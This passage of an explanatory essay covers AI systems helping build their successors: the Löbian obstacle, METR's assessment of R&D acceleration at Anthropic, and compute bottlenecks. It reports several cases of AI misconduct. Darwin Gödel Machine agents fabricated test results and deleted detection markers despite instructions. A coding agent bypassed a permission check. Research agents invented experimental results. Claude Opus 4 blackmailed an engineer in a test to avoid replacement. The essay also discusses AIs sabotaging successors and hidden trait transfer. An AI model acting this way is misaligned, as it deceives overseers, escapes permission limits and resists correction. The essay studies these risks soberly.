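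3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If they prove the statement "if the axioms prove S, then S is true", then they also prove S.
4. Let S be "deleting every file is safe". If the agent could prove the general principle, it could prove the statement in step 3 for this S. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that deleting every file is safe, without knowing anything about the files.
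5. The same reasoning works for any other action. So an agent that could prove the general principle could also prove that every action is safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

An agent with trustworthy axioms therefore cannot approve its successor in this way, although it can approve one that uses weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before, which conflicts with the goal of building more capable machines.

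The theorem rules out one kind of blanket guarantee, but it does not imply that the successor is unsafe or that its goals will change. The agent might still prove something narrower, for example that the successor's code has no access to the command that deletes files. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove a different limit, that no general procedure can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement. This result also allows proofs about particular changes.

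One response is to replace certainty with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A reasoner that uses this method comes to trust its future self. Roughly, if it learns that it will later consider a conjecture at least 90% likely, it will consider the conjecture about 90% likely now. This avoids the obstacle because the reasoner never has to prove its later beliefs correct. But the method needs an impractical amount of computing, and it gives a reason to trust a successor's beliefs about mathematics, not its goals.

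Developers rely on tests. If a new system passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below about 0.3%. That may be acceptable for one system but worrying over a long series of changes. If each of 50 changes had a 0.3% chance of losing the original goal, the chance of losing it at some point would be about 14%. The tests also have to resemble the situations the system will face. Repeating the check many times with another AI system as the judge may add little because, as Lu points out, the usual calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

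### Safety drift

Safety tests are less informative when an agent keeps learning afterwards. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single bad decision can become permanent. A coding agent finishes a task by getting around a permission check, receives a high score, and stores the trick as a reusable skill. It later applies the skill to other tasks without recalling where it came from, and a new model trained on records of this work may learn the trick too.

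Experiments have reproduced several parts of this story. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that coding agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests after accumulating memories of their past work. Agents can also draw the wrong lesson from success: a customer service agent that remembers getting high ratings after giving refunds may start offering refunds nobody asked for. Gong and colleagues describe a newer test, EAL-Bench, which links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions.

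Unwanted traits can also pass to a successor through data that looks harmless. In a 2025 experiment, researchers told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning. It largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights, so it may be a particular danger when a system trains on its own output.

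The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of an agent gaming its score. The model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up report that all the tests had passed, without running the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used their system to look for a scaffold that would stop this. Their scoring program placed markers in the log whenever a tool ran, and recorded a fabrication if the model copied these markers into its own text.

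One agent reduced the fabrications and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two rounds of changes by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still make things up, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. The agents could not see the scoring program in this experiment, and the researchers report that such cheating was more common when agents could see it.

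Most of this evidence concerns one stage of drift at a time. Gong and colleagues emphasise that a model may behave worse after one update without continuing to decline through later ones. Forgetting is only sometimes a safety problem, as when later training weakens a model's learned habit of refusing dangerous requests. To establish that drift accumulates, researchers would need to test every version in a long series for safety as well as skill, which an archive of old versions makes possible.

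Gong and colleagues recommend checking for safety when deciding which changes to keep, so that an unsafe shortcut never becomes the starting point for later versions. This works only if the agent cannot alter the check. In the main hyperagent experiments, agents could rewrite the procedure for improving themselves but not the tests or the rule for choosing which versions to build on. *Hyperagents* treats this restriction as both a safety measure and a limit on self-improvement. An agent that could rewrite its own tests might design more useful ones, but people could no longer rely on the scores to detect drift.

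## Observations of AI models helping to build their successors

An agent that rewrites its scaffold still runs on the same weights. To get a much more capable model, companies usually train new weights, and they now use their existing models for a large part of that work. This work mostly happens in private, so the evidence is mostly what companies publish about themselves or let outsiders see.

### What a model contributes

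Code is the easiest contribution to count. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its AI, Claude, writes much of the code while the engineer directs and reviews. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

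Some of this code makes training faster. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further attempts. AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup for one of the calculations used to train Gemini. This reduced total training time by only 1%, so the calculation must have taken up about 5% of it.

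Models also run experiments. A researcher testing a new training method can have an agent write the code, start some small training runs, fix whatever breaks and plot the results. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) relays one Anthropic researcher's account that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now they try far more of them.

The old model can supply training data too, by writing exercises, worked solutions and programs that check the answers. It can also judge answers. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and trains on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers, and its preferences become the reward in further training.

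Finally, models help evaluate their successors by writing test questions, grading long answers and looking for prompts that make the new model misbehave. This saves people a lot of reading, but a model may miss errors in grading that it would have made itself.

More of this activity need not mean faster progress. A company could write eight times as much code and run three times as many experiments without finding more good ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) therefore tracks several stages separately, including how much its researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they write, how many experiments they run, and how its models score on a capability index.

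### What people and companies still supply

An investigation by METR found that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training at Anthropic, although researchers there described "signs of life" (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). People still choose most of the research questions and decide which small experiments deserve a large, expensive test and whether to release the result.

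The company also provides money and data centres, and it divides the work among teams for data, training and safety, which keep shared code and records that new staff and new models can use. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's recent speed-up. This looks much more like the laboratories that built the microchip than like a single machine redesigning itself, except that one of the company's products now does some of its research.

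In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) suggests testing how far AI research has been automated by imagining that the leading AI company dismissed its whole technical staff. Cotra would call the company's research fully automated if progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%. A much earlier milestone is that progress continues at all. Farming has not reached even that milestone, since tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle if nobody worked on farms. No company has tried this, but METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's progress would have slowed by far more than 25% in October.

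### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether models now improve faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

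METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The index uses models' scores to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that models that took different tests can be compared.

From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

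The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's figures understated its earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make a scale that includes them a worse measure of Anthropic's progress. METR does not choose between these explanations.

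The first months of faster progress could also be explained without feedback from AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered that Anthropic might have trained a much larger model, Mythos, and so brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which fits this idea. However, a one-off jump would not keep progress fast afterwards, and the unreleased models that METR saw made a lasting change look more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that nobody could have seen this from the public models alone. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate a later speed-up.

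Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much was due to AI.

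The 80% refers to the increase in speed, not to all progress. If progress now runs at 2.0 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of 2.0 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the factor would be 1.4 / 1.08 ≈ 1.3.

Anthropic's staff feel much faster than that. In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's caution also draws on a trial it ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI but afterwards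 believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be just as poor at judging how much the tools help them.

The amount of code written gives another estimate of productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week writing code and half deciding what to write, and each program still requires as much deciding. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could at most double their useful output. If they produced eight times as much code, much of it would be of little value, unless AI also helped with the deciding or people could replace careful thought with more attempts.

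The exact figure matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI making progress about twice as fast. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

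### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable whether a company believes AI is advancing dangerously fast or wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

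METR could state its general conclusions and say where redactions mattered. It received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. The published benchmark analysis alone would support a speed-up factor from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have to trust METR's judgement for the narrower claim that the true figure is probably near 2.

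Benchmarks also leave out much of what researchers do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Even in programming, passing a test does not guarantee good work. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, the collection of bug reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. Scores also become less informative as models approach the maximum.

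### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, as Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

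Only a month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the phrase means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next ones, a much looser meaning than improvement that makes further improvement easier.

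Both statements can be true. If good ideas for AI are getting harder to find, as happened with microchips, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep the overall rate of progress steady. DeepMind's situation may also have changed, or its chief may have been speaking loosely in an interview.

DeepMind's report is a useful warning against inferring acceleration from how much code AI writes. But DeepMind assessed itself, as Anthropic does in its reports, and the two companies may differ in how well they use their models. We don't know whether METR would have found an acceleration at DeepMind if it had spent eleven weeks there.

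### Agents on open-ended research

In a typical research project, nobody can say beforehand what a good result would look like. *MLR-Bench* (2025) tested AI agents on 201 open-ended topics from workshops at machine learning conferences. The agents had to propose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Their ideas were coherent and their papers well organised, but the coding agents produced invalid or invented experimental results in about 80% of cases, by one count.

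Those models are well over a year old, and today's are much more capable, so we can't infer much from the figure about how often current agents would fail. The type of failure is more informative. An agent trained to produce papers that look right will sometimes invent what it could not find, especially if nobody checks. Human researchers who depend on that agent must then verify its work, which limits how much time it saves them.

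A bad experiment may also go unnoticed for a long time in AI research. If a new training method appears to help a small model, a company may spend months and many millions of dollars on a larger one before finding out that the method does not help. Much of a senior researcher's job is deciding which results deserve that investment, and no benchmark measures this skill well.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

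AI can speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR published a note on a new paper that models whether feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. A simple version of the condition for this follows from the equation for new ideas that economists apply to chips and crops.

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work of a given standard it can do on a given number of computers. Suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more computers. If A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so research effort grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of research effort in the equation gives

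new ideas per year = θ × A^λ × A^φ = θ × A^(λ + φ)

The growth rate is this number divided by A, or θ × A^(λ + φ − 1). It increases as A increases only if

λ + φ > 1

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth speeds up only if φ is above 1, which economists rarely find. Growth can speed up more easily when AI does the research, because better software also provides more researchers. If φ is below 1, growth then speeds up if and only if the multiplier λ / (1 − φ) is greater than 1. That multiplier was about 5 for microchips and 0.2 to 0.3 for crops.

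AI software seems to lie in between. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated multipliers for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for chess programs and 1.4 for image recognition. The margins of error are wide enough that the true multiplier could be above 1 for chess programs or below 1 for image recognition.

A doubling in the rate of progress, like the one METR estimates for Anthropic, doesn't show that the condition holds. If AI tripled every researcher's productivity and then never got better at helping them, progress would jump at first, then gradually slow to its old rate as the easier ideas ran out. This is because the long-run rate in this equation depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. For progress to stay fast, AI's contribution to research effort has to keep growing each year.

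### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and AI cannot make more computers just by thinking faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to estimate how much AI must be helping if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

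Suppose that better software and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and training compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress has tripled. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and computing power are equally important for improving software, so that research speed is proportional to the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have increased four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the current figure to about ten.

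Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because the result depends heavily on the square root. If research speed were proportional to labour to the power of 0.7, tripling the speed would take only about 5 times as much labour. With a power of 0.3, it would take about 39 times as much.

A more basic question is how easily labour can replace computing power. The table shows how much faster research would become with more labour and the same computers, if both were equally important to begin with. The three rows use elasticities of substitution of 2, 1 and 0.5, where a higher number means that one input can more easily replace the other.

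| Can labour replace computing power? | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| To some extent (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Hardly | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the last row, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could only double the speed of research, because they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

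In the middle row, the multiplier also has to be above 2, instead of above 1, for acceleration to be self-sustaining. The next table shows how long the fourth doubling of software quality takes if AI does all the research, λ is 1, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Multiplier | If only labour matters | If labour and a fixed amount of computing power matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (as for microchips) | 2 months | 6 months |
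| 1.4 (image recognition) | 7 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 34 months |
| 0.8 (chess programs) | 20 months | 57 months |

With a multiplier of 1.4, progress accelerates if it depends only on labour and slows down if it depends equally on labour and computing power. The multiplier and the importance of computing power are both uncertain, so the same theory can predict either an explosion or a slowdown.

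In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their analysis found that the two could replace each other fairly easily, while another, which accounted for the growing size of leading models, found that they hardly could at all. Data from four companies over a decade are not enough to choose between the two versions.

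Both sides have sensible arguments. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to run some tests at close to full size, which keeps growing. But more labour can help a company get more from its computers, because researchers can plan experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and catch errors before they waste a long run. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. And companies are still buying computers very quickly, so assuming a fixed supply is pessimistic for now.

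METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is probably the best current evidence against a strict limit, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A bottleneck might also appear only after AI has sped up everything else.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Others find that much less likely. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave over 50%. These estimates are not very far apart, given how much of the theory the two disagree about. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

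### Traits that pass to a successor

An old model may pass on other traits along with its skills. If it grades a new model's answers and scores flattering ones slightly higher, the new model will learn to flatter. People can look for a trait like this in the answers and the grades. A trait is much harder to notice when it passes through data with no visible connection to it, as in the experiment where one model picked up another's preference for owls from lists of numbers.

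In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues asked a model many times for its favourite animal, and it answered "owl" about 12% of the time. After they trained it on numbers generated by a model that favoured owls, it answered "owl" about 60% of the time. The researchers had removed everything from the training data except plain lists of numbers, so the word "owl" could not have appeared in it.

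They found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in other ways, and had it produce numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful answers to harmless questions close to 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Traits also passed through code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, which companies do use as training data.

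The effect mostly failed when teacher and student started from different weights, and the reason seems to be mathematical. Training a model to favour owls shifts its weights in a certain direction, which slightly alters everything it writes, including numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate those numbers will tend to shift in the same direction. If the student starts from different weights, the adjustments needed to match the numbers have no particular connection to owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. They also showed the effect in a small network trained to imitate a teacher's outputs on images of random noise. It learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

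Showing a model the numbers in a prompt did not pass on the trait either. A later paper by Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect was fragile, since rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

A company that trains each generation from new random weights therefore has some protection from this hidden route, though traits can still pass openly through text and grades. The protection is weaker when the company trains an existing model further on data from a related model. In this respect, a fresh successor may be safer than a system that keeps modifying itself, since people can build it without the old model's weights. But keeping the two separate is less convenient, and filtering the data only by meaning will not be enough.

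### Whether an AI would want a better successor

The argument so far assumes that an AI will do its best to improve the next model, which the legal scholar Peter Salib questions in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People worry about building AI more capable than themselves because it might have different goals and they might be unable to stop it. Salib points out that an AI has the same reason to worry about a system more capable than itself. If it has goals and doesn't know how to give them to its successor, building the successor could prevent it from achieving them. An AI capable of building a better one might also be able to recognize this risk.

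The argument also applies to self-modification, because the changed system might have different goals from the original. The Löbian obstacle gives the argument some theoretical support, since an AI cannot prove in general that an equally strong successor will reason safely.

One reply is that AI systems may solve the problem before they face it. An AI could test many copies of its successor, examine their weights, and make changes small enough to check. It might still hesitate over a large improvement, but many small ones could add up to the same gain. It could also postpone the problem by running faster or making more copies of itself, which would not change its goals.

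Another reply is that an AI could reason as many AI researchers do. They think their work could end in disaster but continue because they expect rivals to go ahead if they stop. Similarly, if an AI's developers are going to replace it anyway, it may do better to help build its successor and try to influence the successor's goals than to refuse and have no influence. On Salib's argument, we should then expect AIs to interfere with their successors rather than refuse to build them, which is not much more reassuring.

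Experiments offer a little evidence that models can act to prevent their own replacement. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values. On Salib's account, a successor with the same values should have been much less of a threat. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, and its behaviour may have come more from stories about threatened machines than from any settled goal.

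For now, an AI's wishes probably make little difference to whether it gets a successor. Companies train models to carry out the tasks they receive, and a request to fix a bug in training code looks much like any other request. People decide when to start the next training run. If companies hand more of those decisions to the models, Salib's question will become more important, and a model that deliberately did worse work on its successor might be hard to tell from one that found the work difficult.
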